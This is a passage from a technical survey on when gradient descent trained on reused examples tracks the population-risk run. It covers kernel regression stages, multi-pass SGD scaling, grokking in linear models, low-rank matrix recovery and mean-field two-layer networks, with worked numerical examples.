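The low-variance coordinates in these simulations were part of the data, but in kernel regression, which also describes wide networks in the lazy regime, features that play the same role come from the kernel. The kernel H(x, z) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. This is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed and usually infinite list of features, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast gradient descent learns it.

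Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, solve both the finite-dataset run and the population run for kernel regression with the squared loss. In their main example, the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs. The kernel's eigenfunctions are then polynomials, with about d^k/k! of degree k. Those of degree k have eigenvalues of order d^(−k), so the population run learns the degree-k part of the target at a training time of about d^k. For d = 100, it learns the linear part near t = 100, the quadratic part near t = 10,000 and the cubic part near t = 1,000,000.

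The theorem assumes that n lies well between two neighbouring powers of d, say d^s and d^(s+1), and that t lies well between d^j and d^(j+1). It gives three results as d grows.

- The population run approaches the best polynomial approximation to the target of degree j.
- The empirical run approaches the best approximation whose degree is the smaller of j and s, so the number of examples limits how complex a function it can learn.
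- The training error matches the population run's risk while t is much smaller than n, and goes to zero once t is much larger than n.

Suppose d = 100 and n = 1,000 = d^1.5, so s = 1. The labels have no noise, and the target has variance 1, of which 0.6 is linear and 0.4 quadratic. In the idealised limit, the errors are as follows.

| Training time | Training error | Test error, empirical run | Test error, population run |
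|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Above 10,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first stage, up to t = 1,000, all three errors agree. The empirical run then interpolates the training set, but its test error still equals that of the population run until about t = 10,000. At that point the population run learns the quadratic part and its error falls below that of the empirical run. The empirical run can't match it because a quadratic polynomial in 100 dimensions has about 5,000 coefficients, and 1,000 examples are too few to determine them.

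The runs agree during interpolation because the high-degree polynomials in the kernel let the training-set run fit its labels while hardly changing its predictions at new inputs. These polynomials contribute close to zero to the similarity between two different inputs, but an amount of order one to an input's similarity with itself. The high-degree part of the kernel matrix on the training set is therefore close to a constant κ times the identity matrix. This part fits whatever the linear functions leave over, including any label noise, at a rate of κ/n, which is why interpolation happens near t = n. The fit adds a narrow spike to the prediction at each training input. A new input has close to zero high-degree similarity to every training input, so the spikes hardly change the prediction there. Ghosh and colleagues note that κ also acts like a built-in ridge penalty.

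How much the spikes affect predictions at a new input depends on the dimension. With 1,000 examples and about 5,000 quadratic features, the variance of the summed spikes at a new input is roughly a fifth of the variance they fit on the training set. This share is of order n/d². When n = d^1.5, it goes to zero as d grows, but only at the rate 1/√d.

### What the kernel theorem assumes

The general version of the theorem applies to any sequence of kernels that satisfies three main conditions, each of which supports a step in this explanation.

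One condition is that the kernel diagonal concentrates, meaning the high-degree part of H(x, x) is nearly the same for all training inputs. Otherwise the constant κ would differ between examples, and some examples would act as if they had a stronger penalty. The eigenvalues in this part must also be spread over many eigenfunctions, so that similarities between different inputs stay small.

The spectral gap conditions require the eigenvalues that the n examples can resolve to lie well above κ/n, and the rest well below it. They also require a similar gap around 1/t, so that at time t the population run has learned each eigenfunction either almost completely or hardly at all.

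Hypercontractivity concerns the leading eigenfunctions. For any function h that combines finitely many of them, and any fixed q, it requires

(E|h|^(2q))^(1/(2q)) ≤ C · (E h²)^(1/2).

This condition ensures that most of a function's variance doesn't come from rare inputs that a training set could miss, so averages over the training examples are close to population averages. The remaining requirements are mild, such as a bound on a moment of the target slightly higher than the second.

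The period in which only the training error falls disappears when n is close to an integer power of d. For example, if n is close to d², interpolation happens near t = d², which is also when the population run learns the quadratic part. The period also disappears if the target is a noiseless polynomial that the empirical run has already learned in full.

Ghosh and colleagues check the theorem with d = 400, n = 8,000 and noiseless labels. The steps in the error curves are less sharp than in the limit, but all three stages are visible. They also train two-layer networks with 400,000 neurons and fixed random first-layer weights, using minibatches of 50, step size 0.1 and momentum. One reuses the 8,000 examples and the other draws fresh ones. Their error curves have the same shape as the kernel curves.

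In another example, cyclically shifting the input's coordinates does not change the target, and the kernel has the same symmetry. The empirical run then behaves as if it had d times as many examples. For d = 100 and n = 1,000, it learns the quadratic part of the target, interpolates near t = 100,000 instead of the ordinary kernel's 1,000, and stays close to the population run until about t = 1,000,000. It also ends with a lower test error than the ordinary kernel. Stability bounds of the kind Hardt and colleagues proved favour short training, but here the kernel that fits faster generalises worse.

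The theorem explains how test error can stay on the population curve while training error goes to zero, the pattern Nakkiran and colleagues found with image classifiers. It assumes fixed features, squared loss and inputs without low-dimensional structure. The time axis is logarithmic. In the example, a run would have to continue for ten times as long as it took to interpolate before the population run reached a lower test error. Practitioners usually stop well before that.

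### When n is proportional to d

For a linear kernel, the theorem does not cover the case where n and d grow in proportion, as in the isotropic example with d/n = 4. The gap does not vanish in this case, but it is predictable. After one gradient step of size η from zero weights, the population weights are 2ηw*. If w* has length 1, each empirical weight equals the corresponding population weight plus a nearly Gaussian, mean-zero error with variance 4η²(1 + σ²)/n. The squared length of the error over all d weights is about 4η²(1 + σ²)d/n, compared with 4η² for the population weights. Without noise, the squared length of the error is about 1% of that of the population weights when d/n is 0.01, and about four times as large when d/n is 4.

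The later steps are harder to describe because they reuse the same examples. The error in the second gradient is correlated with the error already in the weights, and every further step adds more correlations. For the squared loss, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ account for all of these correlations, and the figures in the first table are calculated from those eigenvalues. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) uses the same approach to solve for the learning curves in a more general setting, where the label and the trained model depend on two different linear transformations of the same Gaussian vector.

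Other losses have no such shortcut. *Gradient Descent Inference in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Han and Xu, 2024) describes gradient descent for a general class of losses, including non-convex ones, when n is proportional to d. The result holds for inputs with independent coordinates, which need not be Gaussian. At each step the weights behave like the sum of three parts: a combination of all earlier weights, a multiple of the true signal, and a Gaussian error on the same scale as the weights themselves. Two matrices describe how strongly the current step depends on the earlier ones. A recursion called state evolution computes these matrices and the size of the error one step at a time, without simulating the d weights.

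Han and Xu also use the description to estimate test error from the training set. Predictions on training examples lean towards their labels because the weights were fitted to those labels. Their method corrects each training prediction by a weighted sum of loss derivatives from all earlier steps, then averages the loss over the corrected predictions. This estimates the test error of the empirical run at every step without holding out any examples. They leave open whether fresh-sample SGD with one example per step has a similar description.

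### Several passes over the same examples

Real data rarely have equal variance in every direction, and a decaying spectrum can delay the separation for many epochs. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) studies multi-pass SGD on Gaussian inputs where the i-th direction has variance i^(−a) and contributes i^(−b) to the variance of the label, with a and b above 1. The model has M weights and takes a random linear compression of the input. When M is large enough, the paper's bounds follow from a simple count.

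By training time t, gradient descent has learned roughly the first k = t^(1/a) directions, because the later ones have variance below 1/t. The signal in the remaining directions contributes about k^(1−b) to the excess risk, and the noise in the learned directions contributes about k/n. The total is smallest when the two contributions are equal, at k = n^(1/b), or t = n^(a/b).

With a = 2, b = 1.5, n = 10,000 and constants set to one, a single pass learns about 100 directions and reaches an excess risk of 0.1. The best stopping time comes after about 21 passes, with about 460 directions learned and an excess risk of 0.046. Until then, the unlearned signal dominates the excess risk, and k passes over n examples give the same order of excess risk as one pass over kn fresh examples. The departure time here is therefore n^(a/b), or more than 21 epochs. Lin and colleagues predict that the excess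 risk scales as n^(−0.25) for one pass and n^(−0.33) for the optimal number, and the exponents fitted to simulations with 10,000 input dimensions and 1,000 weights are close to both.

The result matters most when a is larger than b. If a is smaller than b, the ideal time n^(a/b) is shorter than one epoch, and a single pass with a well-chosen step size already achieves the best rate. The equivalence holds only for rates, so reused examples could still be worse than fresh ones by a constant factor. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies the same trade-off using an effective reuse rate, which depends on the number of epochs and the number of examples. It derives how this rate scales in strongly convex linear regression when the one-pass and multi-epoch runs each use a near-optimal learning rate.

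SGD that reuses examples one at a time also has sampling noise that full-batch gradient descent does not. Averaged over the random order of the examples, the SGD weights in this model equal the full-batch weights, so the noise can only raise the expected test error. Lin and colleagues bound the increase and show that it vanishes as the step size goes to zero.

### Grokking, or separation followed by a late return

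In the examples so far, the empirical run either stays close to the population run or falls behind permanently. Its test error can also catch up with the population run's long after it has fitted the training data. Researchers first described this delayed improvement, called grokking, in networks that learn modular arithmetic.

Ordinary linear regression can show the effect. With isotropic inputs, no label noise and d/n = 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is only about 0.0026. A weight error of size e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s adds se² to the training error but e² to the test error. Weight errors in directions with small eigenvalues therefore add little to the training error, and gradient descent on the sample corrects them slowly. Starting from zero weights and an initial error of 1, the training error falls below 0.001 at about t = 10, but the test error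 does so only at about t = 150. Under gradient descent on the population risk, the test error falls below 0.001 at t = 1.7.

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) analyses linear models of this kind, with Gaussian inputs, about as many dimensions as examples and no weight decay. In their review of it, Gning and Dohmatob point out that part of the sharpness of grokking can come from measuring accuracy, which jumps when a smoothly falling error crosses a threshold. Label noise would disrupt the late return, adding 9σ² to the final excess risk when d/n = 0.9.

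When d is larger than n, the training loss cannot correct errors in the directions that the data do not span. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, can remove them. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that this produces grokking in ridge regression when the initial weights are large and random and the labels follow a linear target exactly. The loss quickly corrects the weights in the directions that the data span, but in the others each step only multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the strength of the weight decay. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the time to fit the training data that does not depend on λ, and a lower bound on the time to generalise that is proportional to 1/λ.

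Their standard experiment has 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. For an error threshold of 0.01, their formulas give a fitting time of at most about 1,500 steps and a generalisation time of at least about 12,000. A direct calculation gives roughly 200 steps for fitting and 22,500 for generalisation. Gradient descent on the population risk with the same weight decay would reach the threshold after about 2,100 steps. The test errors of the finite-dataset and population runs therefore separate within a few hundred steps and meet again only after tens of thousands.

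The model learns little during this wait. The target weights in the experiment have length 1 and each feature has variance 1/1,000, so a model with all weights at zero has a test error of 0.001, already below the threshold. Test error falls mainly because weight decay erases the random starting weights, so starting from zero weights would avoid the delay. Xu and colleagues describe grokking in their setting as a move from a misspecified to a well-specified prior.

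Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, shows that a missing direction can delay generalisation only if it leaves every training prediction unchanged but alters predictions elsewhere. Some missing directions have no effect on predictions for any input in the population, so their slow decay is harmless. Kim also finds that with momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) when the weight decay is part of the gradient. With β = 0.9, the 22,500 steps above become about 2,250. If the optimiser instead applies weight decay separately from the momentum, as many do, the factor 1 − β disappears and the delay returns to its original length. When Kim trained a neural network on modular addition at different settings, the delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ). The theory does not cover the features that such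 a network builds during training, or grokking without weight decay.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a model in which grokking can occur without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents generalisation. Each input has one core feature, equal to the label (plus or minus one) times a small number ε, and d nuisance features that are pure noise. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each nuisance feature by a single weight. Because uv starts small and ε is small, the model learns the core feature slowly, while the nuisance weights soon fit most of the training labels.

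With n = 400 and d = 360, the nuisance features alone can account for about 90% of the variance of the training labels, enough to classify nearly all of them correctly. That leaves only 10% of the error to drive learning of the core feature. The characteristic time for learning it is 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)), which is 500 for ε = 0.01, compared with 50 on the population risk. Test accuracy stays near 50% until the core feature outweighs the nuisance features. If the core feature's contribution starts at 0.001 of its final value, the formula predicts that test accuracy reaches 95% at about t = 4,250. If the nuisance weights start at zero, they stay there in the population run, which therefore classifies every new input correctly from the beginning.

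In this example, weight decay above about 0.00017 keeps the core feature too weak for the model ever to reach 95%. As d/n approaches 1, the nuisance weights that fit the labels grow so large that the model must learn the core feature almost perfectly before its predictions on new inputs improve, which adds a further delay. When d exceeds n, the nuisance features can fit every training label by themselves, so no training error remains to drive learning of the core feature, and the empirical run stays at chance on new data.

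## Nonlinear models proved to follow the population run

Most nonlinear models have no exact solution, so proofs about them again bound the gradient error. Bounds over a whole region of weights are of little use when the weights far outnumber the examples. Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari (2019), in *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity*, argue that such bounds are also stronger than necessary, because gradient descent from a given start follows a single path and the gradient error matters only along it. The population risk may likewise have poor local minima, provided the population run does not end in one. This helps with neural networks, where swapping two neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, so each minimum of an m-neuron network generally has m! copies, with many saddle points between them.

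The empirical path depends on the training examples, but drawing fresh examples at each step removes this dependence. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, prove that a network whose loss is already low converges to the network that generated its labels. They prove this for the population risk, then extend it to data by drawing a new batch at every step. Their bound requires a billion examples per step over 100 steps when its constants are set to one, there is a single generating neuron and 100 input dimensions, and the step size, target loss and failure probability are each 0.1. Javanmard and co-authors use one-pass SGD, which needs only one new example per step.

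Neither method covers a run that reuses the same data. For such a run, one can look for a set of weights that does not depend on the sample and that the population run never leaves. If the empirical and population gradients are close everywhere in this set, they are close along the empirical path for as long as it stays in the set, even though that path depends on the data.

### Recovering a low-rank matrix

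In matrix recovery, the set consists of low-rank matrices. The unknown X* is a symmetric d × d matrix of rank r with no negative eigenvalues. Each training example is a random symmetric matrix A with a label y = ⟨A, X*⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The model predicts ⟨A, UUᵀ⟩, where U is a d × d matrix of weights, and training minimises the squared error. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) prove that gradient descent recovers X* from about dr² examples, up to logarithmic factors, although U has d² weights.

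Suppose that d = 100, n = 1,000 and X* = uuᵀ for a hidden unit vector u. X* then has rank one and depends on only 100 numbers. A general symmetric matrix of this size has 5,050 distinct entries, and U has 10,000 weights. Let Q = UUᵀ − X* be the model's current error. With constants absorbed into η, a step on the population risk changes U to U − ηQU. A step on the empirical risk uses an estimate of Q instead:

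Q̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, Q⟩ Aᵢ.

For a fixed Q, the expected value of Q̂ is Q, but with only 1,000 examples Q̂ is a poor estimate of Q's 5,050 entries. The difference Q̂ − Q has a norm of about 2.2‖Q‖, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The 1,000 equations ⟨Aᵢ, Q⟩ = 0 also have a 4,050-dimensional space of symmetric solutions. At weights whose error lies in that space, the training loss and the empirical gradient are both zero, however large the error is.

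Low-rank matrices cannot hide in this way. The measurements have the restricted isometry property of rank r, with constant δ, if every matrix X of rank at most r satisfies

(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖².

Gaussian measurements have this property with high probability once n exceeds a constant times dr/δ². This requirement on n comes from a covering argument like the one described earlier, but the grid has about dr dimensions instead of d² because a rank-r matrix depends on about dr numbers. In the example, the middle quantity lies between about 0.3‖X‖² and 2.1‖X‖² for all rank-one matrices at once, by a standard estimate for Gaussian matrices. Because the property holds for all low-rank matrices at once, it still applies when X depends on the measurements.

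The property also limits how strongly the sampling error can push the weights in any one direction. The entries of Q̂ − Q are large in total but spread over the whole matrix. If Q has rank one and length 1, the largest eigenvalue of Q̂ − Q is only about √(2d/n) = 0.45. The gradient multiplies Q̂ by U, so the error has little effect in directions where U is small.

### How a small start keeps the run near low rank

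Suppose that U starts at α times the identity matrix. Under gradient flow on the population risk, UUᵀ has one eigenvalue p along u and 99 equal eigenvalues q in the other directions, which follow

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p) and dq/dt = −2q².

All of them start at α². The table shows the population run from a small and a large start.

| Training time | p, α = 0.001 | q, α = 0.001 | p, α = 1 | q, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
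| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.005 |

From the small initialization, p grows to 1 while the other eigenvalues stay near zero, so the population run passes only through nearly rank-one matrices. While UUᵀ is negligible, Q is close to −X*, so the empirical run multiplies U by nearly the same matrix at every step. This repeated multiplication is the power method, a standard way to find the leading eigenvectors of a matrix.

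Along u, the weights of the empirical run grow at a rate of about 1, while in the worst of the other directions the sampling error makes them grow at about 0.45. The part along u reaches order one at about t = 7. By then the worst of the other directions has grown roughly twentyfold, from 0.001 to 0.02, and contributes only 0.0004 to UUᵀ. As UUᵀ approaches X*, Q and the sampling error both shrink, which slows the unwanted growth. Starting from 0.000001 doubles the time needed but leaves a contribution of only about 0.0000001. By this estimate, the final error falls as a power of α, while the training time grows only logarithmically as α shrinks.

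Li and colleagues make this comparison rigorous for rank one. They split U into a signal part along u and an error part E perpendicular to it. While the signal is below 1/2, each step multiplies it by at least 1 + η/3. The step also multiplies the size of E by at most 1 + 2ηδ and adds at most 2ηδ times the size of the signal. Since δ is small, the signal reaches order one long before E does. The signal must grow quickly because the distance from the set of low-rank matrices can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

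For higher ranks, the leading eigenvalues grow at different speeds, and splitting the space into two fixed subspaces gives a much weaker result. The proof instead tracks an r-dimensional subspace that changes during the run, and shows that E stays within a constant factor of its initial size. If the non-zero eigenvalues of X* all equal 1, the bound on ‖UUᵀ − X*‖² is of order α√d. With constants set to one, d = 100 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound is 10⁻⁹ and holds from about t = 28 to t = 10,000, so early stopping is unnecessary over this long period.

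The rank-one theorem assumes the restricted isometry property of rank 4 with a small δ, and the paper gives δ = 0.01 as sufficient. With these values, the formula dr/δ² gives 4 million examples for d = 100, far more than the 5,050 unknown entries. The formula gives fewer than d² examples only when d exceeds 40,000. In simulations with a rank-one target, however, gradient descent on U recovered X* accurately with as few as 5d examples.

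### What a large start breaks

When started from α = 1, the population run still reaches X*, though slowly. The empirical run starts at UUᵀ = I, which has rank 100, and its error Q has a length of about 10. At that point the largest eigenvalue is about 4.5 for the sampling error and 1 for the population gradient, so the empirical run leaves the population run almost immediately. Many matrices other than X* fit all 1,000 labels exactly, and the empirical gradient is zero once the run reaches one of them.

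Li and colleagues simulated this with rank-5 matrices and 25d examples. Starting from the identity, gradient descent reduced the relative training error to below 0.0001, but the relative test error stayed at around 0.1. The gap between training and test error narrowed as they reduced α. With d = 100, SGD from the identity reached a training error of 10⁻⁷ but still did badly on new measurements.

Starting from small weights is not enough if the model is linear in its weights. Gradient descent directly on the 5,050 entries of a symmetric matrix is an isotropic linear regression like the one in the previous section, with about five weights per example. Starting from zero, it would recover only about a fifth of X*, measured by squared length. The factor U matters because its updates are proportional to its current weights, so strong directions grow much faster than weak ones. Li and colleagues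 also tried gradient descent on the matrix itself, projecting after each step to remove negative eigenvalues. This method needed more examples than gradient descent on U, and its results worsened as d rose from 100 to 150.

In *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021), Stöger and Soltanolkotabi extend the theory to random starts and to factors U with any number of columns above the true rank. They prove that the early steps closely match the power method. After this alignment phase, the run moves away from saddle points and then converges quickly to X*, up to an error that depends on α. Extra columns shorten the alignment phase, because a larger random start already overlaps more with the right directions. When U has at least 2r columns, their bound on ‖UUᵀ − X*‖ is proportional to α^(21/16), so making the start ten times smaller lowers the bound by a factor of about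 20. They contrast this with the lazy regime, where gradient descent needs a large start and does not recover X*.

Their theorem requires a number of examples proportional to dr². The dependence on d is the best possible, but simulations suggest that the true dependence on r is linear. The required α can be extremely small. If κ is the largest non-zero singular value of the true factor divided by the smallest, and U is square, the condition on α includes the factor (2κ²)^(−6κ²), which is 1/64 for κ = 1 but about 2 × 10⁻²² for κ = 2.

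A network that squares each neuron's projection of the input x and adds up the results computes ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩, so learning it is matrix recovery with xxᵀ in place of A. Li and colleagues prove that a network with d neurons can learn a target with r neurons from a number of examples proportional to d, for fixed r and up to logarithmic factors. The matrices xxᵀ do not have the restricted isometry property, so the proof needs a modified version of gradient descent. This version drops examples on which the network's output is too large and rescales the weights after each step, using the total squared length of the target weights. Li and colleagues leave ordinary gradient descent on this network as an open problem.

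### Wide networks as a moving distribution of neurons

Other activations do not reduce to a matrix problem, but a very wide network has a different simplification. Its output depends only on how its neurons are distributed, and not on their order. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) use this to describe training in the mean-field regime. Their network is

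f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ σ(x; θᵢ),

where neuron i has D weights θᵢ and output σ(x; θᵢ). Under gradient flow on the population risk, with the squared loss, each neuron moves according to

dθᵢ/dt = −2∇Ψ(θᵢ), where Ψ(θ) = E[(f(x) − y)σ(x; θ)].

Ψ measures the correlation between a neuron's output and the network's current error, and each neuron moves in the direction that lowers this correlation fastest. Neurons influence one another only through f. If m is very large and the neurons start at independent random positions, the randomness averages out and their distribution follows a deterministic equation in which neurons move continuously and none appear or disappear.

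The theorem compares this limit with fresh-sample SGD on a finite network. Let T be the total training time and η the step size. Under smoothness and boundedness conditions, the difference between the population risk of the network and that of the limiting distribution is, at every step up to time T, at most

C·exp(CT) · √max(1/m, η) · (√(D + log(m/η)) + z),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−z²). The constant C does not depend on m, D or η. For a fixed T, the approximation is therefore good when m is much larger than D and η is much smaller than 1/D.

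With D = 100, a million neurons, a step size of one millionth, C = 1 and z = 2, the bound is 0.013 without the exponential factor. With that factor, it is 0.036 at T = 1 and about 2 at T = 5. The run to T = 1 trains a network with 100 million weights on a million examples. A bound based on the total number of weights could not cover this run, but in this bound only the number of weights per neuron matters.

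Mei and colleagues apply the theorem to classifying inputs from two Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different variances. The problem is the same in every direction, so they only need to track the distribution of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. They prove that, for high-dimensional inputs and a suitable starting point, SGD gets close to the lowest possible risk with a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, however wide the network is.

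Following the population run does not guarantee a good result. Another experiment with the same type of data used an activation that first falls and then rises. The 800-neuron network ended at low or high risk depending on the length of its initial random weights, and the limiting equation predicted both outcomes. In the high-risk case, more data would not have helped, because the population run itself got stuck.

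### The exponential factor

The factor exp(CT) comes from the recursion for the distance between two runs. A neuron that is slightly out of place changes the network's error, which affects every neuron's gradient. Mei and colleagues do not expect a better dependence on T in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics, such as those near a saddle point, where small differences grow exponentially.

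The bound can still be far too pessimistic. Javanmard and colleagues train networks that approximate a function by a sum of m bumps of width b, adjusting only the positions of the bumps. In d dimensions, the exponent in their bound is proportional to T/b^(d+2), which is 8,000T when d = 1 and b = 1/20. In their simulations, however, the risk of a network with 200 bumps closely followed the limiting equation, apart from a small error due to the width of the bumps. The agreement broke down with 20 bumps. They call explaining the theory's accuracy at moderate sizes an outstanding challenge.

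The exponential factor also affects how many examples a proof requires. In fresh-sample SGD with step size η, n examples give a training time of T = nη. Longer training brings the population run closer to its minimum but increases the tracking error. Suppose the excess risk of the population run falls like exp(−T) and the tracking error is √η·exp(cT). A general calculation by Javanmard and colleagues gives a total error of about n^(−1/(2 + 2c)) at the best step size, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million examples, this is 0.03 if c = 1 and 0.5 if c = 9.

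The constant in the exponent thus becomes the power to which the number of examples is raised. The same happens with the dimension d whenever training must last for a time proportional to log d, because exp(c·log d) equals d^c. Learning a hidden direction from a random start often takes that long, because a random unit vector in d dimensions typically has an overlap of only about 1/√d with any given direction.

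### Comparing the growth of the error with the growth of the signal

An exponentially growing error is harmless if the quantity being learned grows just as fast. For example, if a single weight follows dw/dt = w(1 − w²) and two runs start at 0.001 and 0.0011, the second run is at about 0.536 when the first reaches 0.5. The distance between them has grown by a factor of 360, but the weight in the first run has grown by a factor of 500, so the relative error has not increased.

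Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, apply this idea to a neural network trained on the same n examples throughout. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, which describes a network in the lazy regime.) The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the labels follow a noiseless single-index model, y = φ(u · x), where φ is an unknown polynomial with only even powers up to the fourth. The network is the two-layer one from the first section with every output weight aᵢ fixed at 1, and its activation s is also a polynomial of degree four. The weight vectors wᵢ start at random points on the unit sphere and are trained by projected gradient flow, which keeps them at length one.

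In the population run of an infinitely wide network, symmetry makes the loss depend only on the distribution of the alignments c = u · w. Apart from small corrections for finite d, the loss is a weighted sum of two squares,

(E[c²] − γ₂)² and (E[c⁴] − γ₄)²,

where γ₂ and γ₄ are ratios between coefficients of φ and of s. The network fits the target when the averages of c² and c⁴ over its neurons match these two numbers. In general, the neurons should not all point along u.

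At the start, a typical alignment is about 1/√d. During a long first phase, every alignment grows at nearly the same relative rate g(t), so dc/dt ≈ g(t)c, as in the power method. The loss barely changes until the alignments have grown by a factor of about √d, up to logarithmic factors. This takes time proportional to log d. The rest of training is much shorter, and the loss falls quickly. The proof has to rule out saddle points at which all the neurons have the same alignment. It tracks how the difference in log(c/√(1 − c²)) between pairs of neurons changes, and uses this to show that the neurons stay spread out.

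### The coupling step by step

To compare this ideal run with the real one, Mahankali and colleagues add an intermediate process. Its m neurons start at the same random positions as those of the real network, but they move as if they belonged to the infinitely wide network trained on the population risk. They do not influence one another, so at any time they are a random sample of m neurons from the ideal run. The mean squared difference between the outputs of the intermediate and ideal networks is therefore at most about d²/m, up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the activation.

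Each neuron of the real network then has a partner in the intermediate process. The difference δ between the two partners' weight vectors is zero at the start. The rate of change of ‖δ‖² is the sum of three terms. The table gives their approximate bounds during the first phase, leaving out logarithmic factors, the coefficients of the activation and some smaller sampling terms. Δ is the root-mean-square distance between partners.

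| Source of error | What differs | Bound on the term |
|---|---|---|
| Population dynamics | The partners are at different points of the same gradient field | 2g‖δ‖² |
| Finite width | The real network's output differs from that of the infinitely wide one | (d/√m + Δ)‖δ‖ |
| Finite samples | The gradient uses n examples instead of the whole distribution | √(d/n)‖δ‖ |

Only the population term can grow exponentially. Its bound allows ‖δ‖² to grow at the relative rate 2g, the same rate as the squared alignment c². In the worst case, δ points along u and the error grows exactly as the signal does. The actual bound has a correction of relative size 1/log d, which increases the error by only a constant factor over the first phase.

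The finite-width term needs more care because its Δ‖δ‖ part could by itself add a constant to the growth rate, which would multiply the error by a power of d over a time proportional to log d. But this part almost cancels when averaged over all neurons, leaving only a term of order Δ³. The proof therefore bounds the average and largest distances together, by induction over time. The induction must also show that Δ stays below 1/√d, because the bound on the finite-sample term holds only in that range.

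These bounds explain the sizes in the theorem. The finite-sample term adds distance at a rate of about √(d/n), and the first phase can amplify it by about √d, which gives a final distance of about d/√n. This is below 1/√d when n exceeds d³. The same calculation for the finite-width term gives d^1.5/√m, which is below 1/√d when m exceeds d⁴. The theorem holds for n of about d^μ, with any constant μ above 3, and a width of at least about d^(2.5+μ/2). For μ = 3.1, this means about d^3.1 examples and d^4.05 neurons. If d = 100, these are about 1.6 million examples and 126 million neurons, or nearly 8,000 weights per example.

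A cruder bound on the population term would have greatly weakened the result. If the bound had allowed the error to grow at k times the rate of the signal, the first phase could have amplified the error by d^(k/2), and the same calculation would have required about d^(2+k) examples, or d⁴ for k = 2.

Kernel methods, by contrast, need about d⁴ examples to learn the same target. Mahankali and colleagues' lower bound covers any kernel that is a function of the inner product of two inputs, including the kernel of the lazy regime. If n is at most d⁴/(ln d)⁶, then with probability at least 1/2 every predictor that uses such a kernel has an error of at least three quarters of the variance of the target's quartic part. The kernel regression solution in the previous section also suggests that learning polynomials of degree four takes about d⁴ examples. With d^3.1 examples, a lazy network would miss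 the quartic part however long it trained, while a mean-field network stays close to its population run until it has learned most of the target.

However, this separation is asymptotic. For d = 100, the kernel bound d⁴/(ln d)⁶ is only about 10,500, far below d³. Even ignoring the logarithmic factors in the network's bound, the kernel bound is larger than d³ only when d is above about 24 million. The theorem's guaranteed accuracy also improves very slowly with d. The root-mean-square error, relative to the scale of the activation, is of order 1/log log d, which is still about 0.35 at d = 24 million.

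Ordinary gradient descent on the n examples, with renormalisation after each step, has the same guarantee if the step size is smaller than a high enough power of 1/d. Mahankali and colleagues leave open whether a network of this kind can learn from fewer than d³ examples. They point out that a single neuron can learn from about d examples in related problems where the population loss gives a similarly strong initial signal.

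### Trained second layers, label noise and long training

The quartic example fixes all the output weights aᵢ at 1, which limits the functions the network can represent. An exact fit requires γ₂² ≤ γ₄ ≤ γ₂ ≤ 1, because γ₂ and γ₄ must be the averages of c² and c⁴ over some set of alignments c. The theorem excludes the boundary case γ₄ = γ₂² and assumes that γ₂ is small. Training the output weights would remove much of the limit on what the network can represent, but the neurons would then no longer have equal influence.

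The framework of Mei and colleagues allows each neuron's parameters to include its output weight, but their main theorem assumes that the neuron's output is bounded, which fails if the output weight can grow without limit. When they trained output weights in a simulation with 800 ReLU neurons and 320 input dimensions, the limiting equation still predicted the risk well.

Label noise is easy to include when SGD uses each example once, because each new example has independent noise, and Javanmard and colleagues explicitly allow it. The two proofs for reused data assume noiseless labels, although Li and colleagues say their analysis can handle a small amount of Gaussian noise. Without noise, the sampling error in matrix recovery disappears as UUᵀ approaches X*. Label noise adds a term to the empirical gradient that does not depend on the model's error, so it remains even when UUᵀ equals X*.

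In the example with d = 100 and n = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue of this extra part is about 0.45τ. For τ = 0.1, the weights in the worst direction therefore grow at a rate of about 0.045. If they start at 0.001, they start fitting the noise at roughly t = 100, whereas the model learns X* by about t = 10. A smaller start would delay the overfitting only in proportion to log(1/α).

The proofs also cover only a limited period of training. For the quartic target, the guarantee applies at a time proportional to log d, when the loss has just become small. After the first phase, the bound on the distance between partners grows too quickly to be useful over another period of that length. The coupling therefore cannot follow a wide network all the way to interpolating noisy labels, which takes much longer than learning the hidden direction.

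## Problems where reused and fresh samples provably give different results

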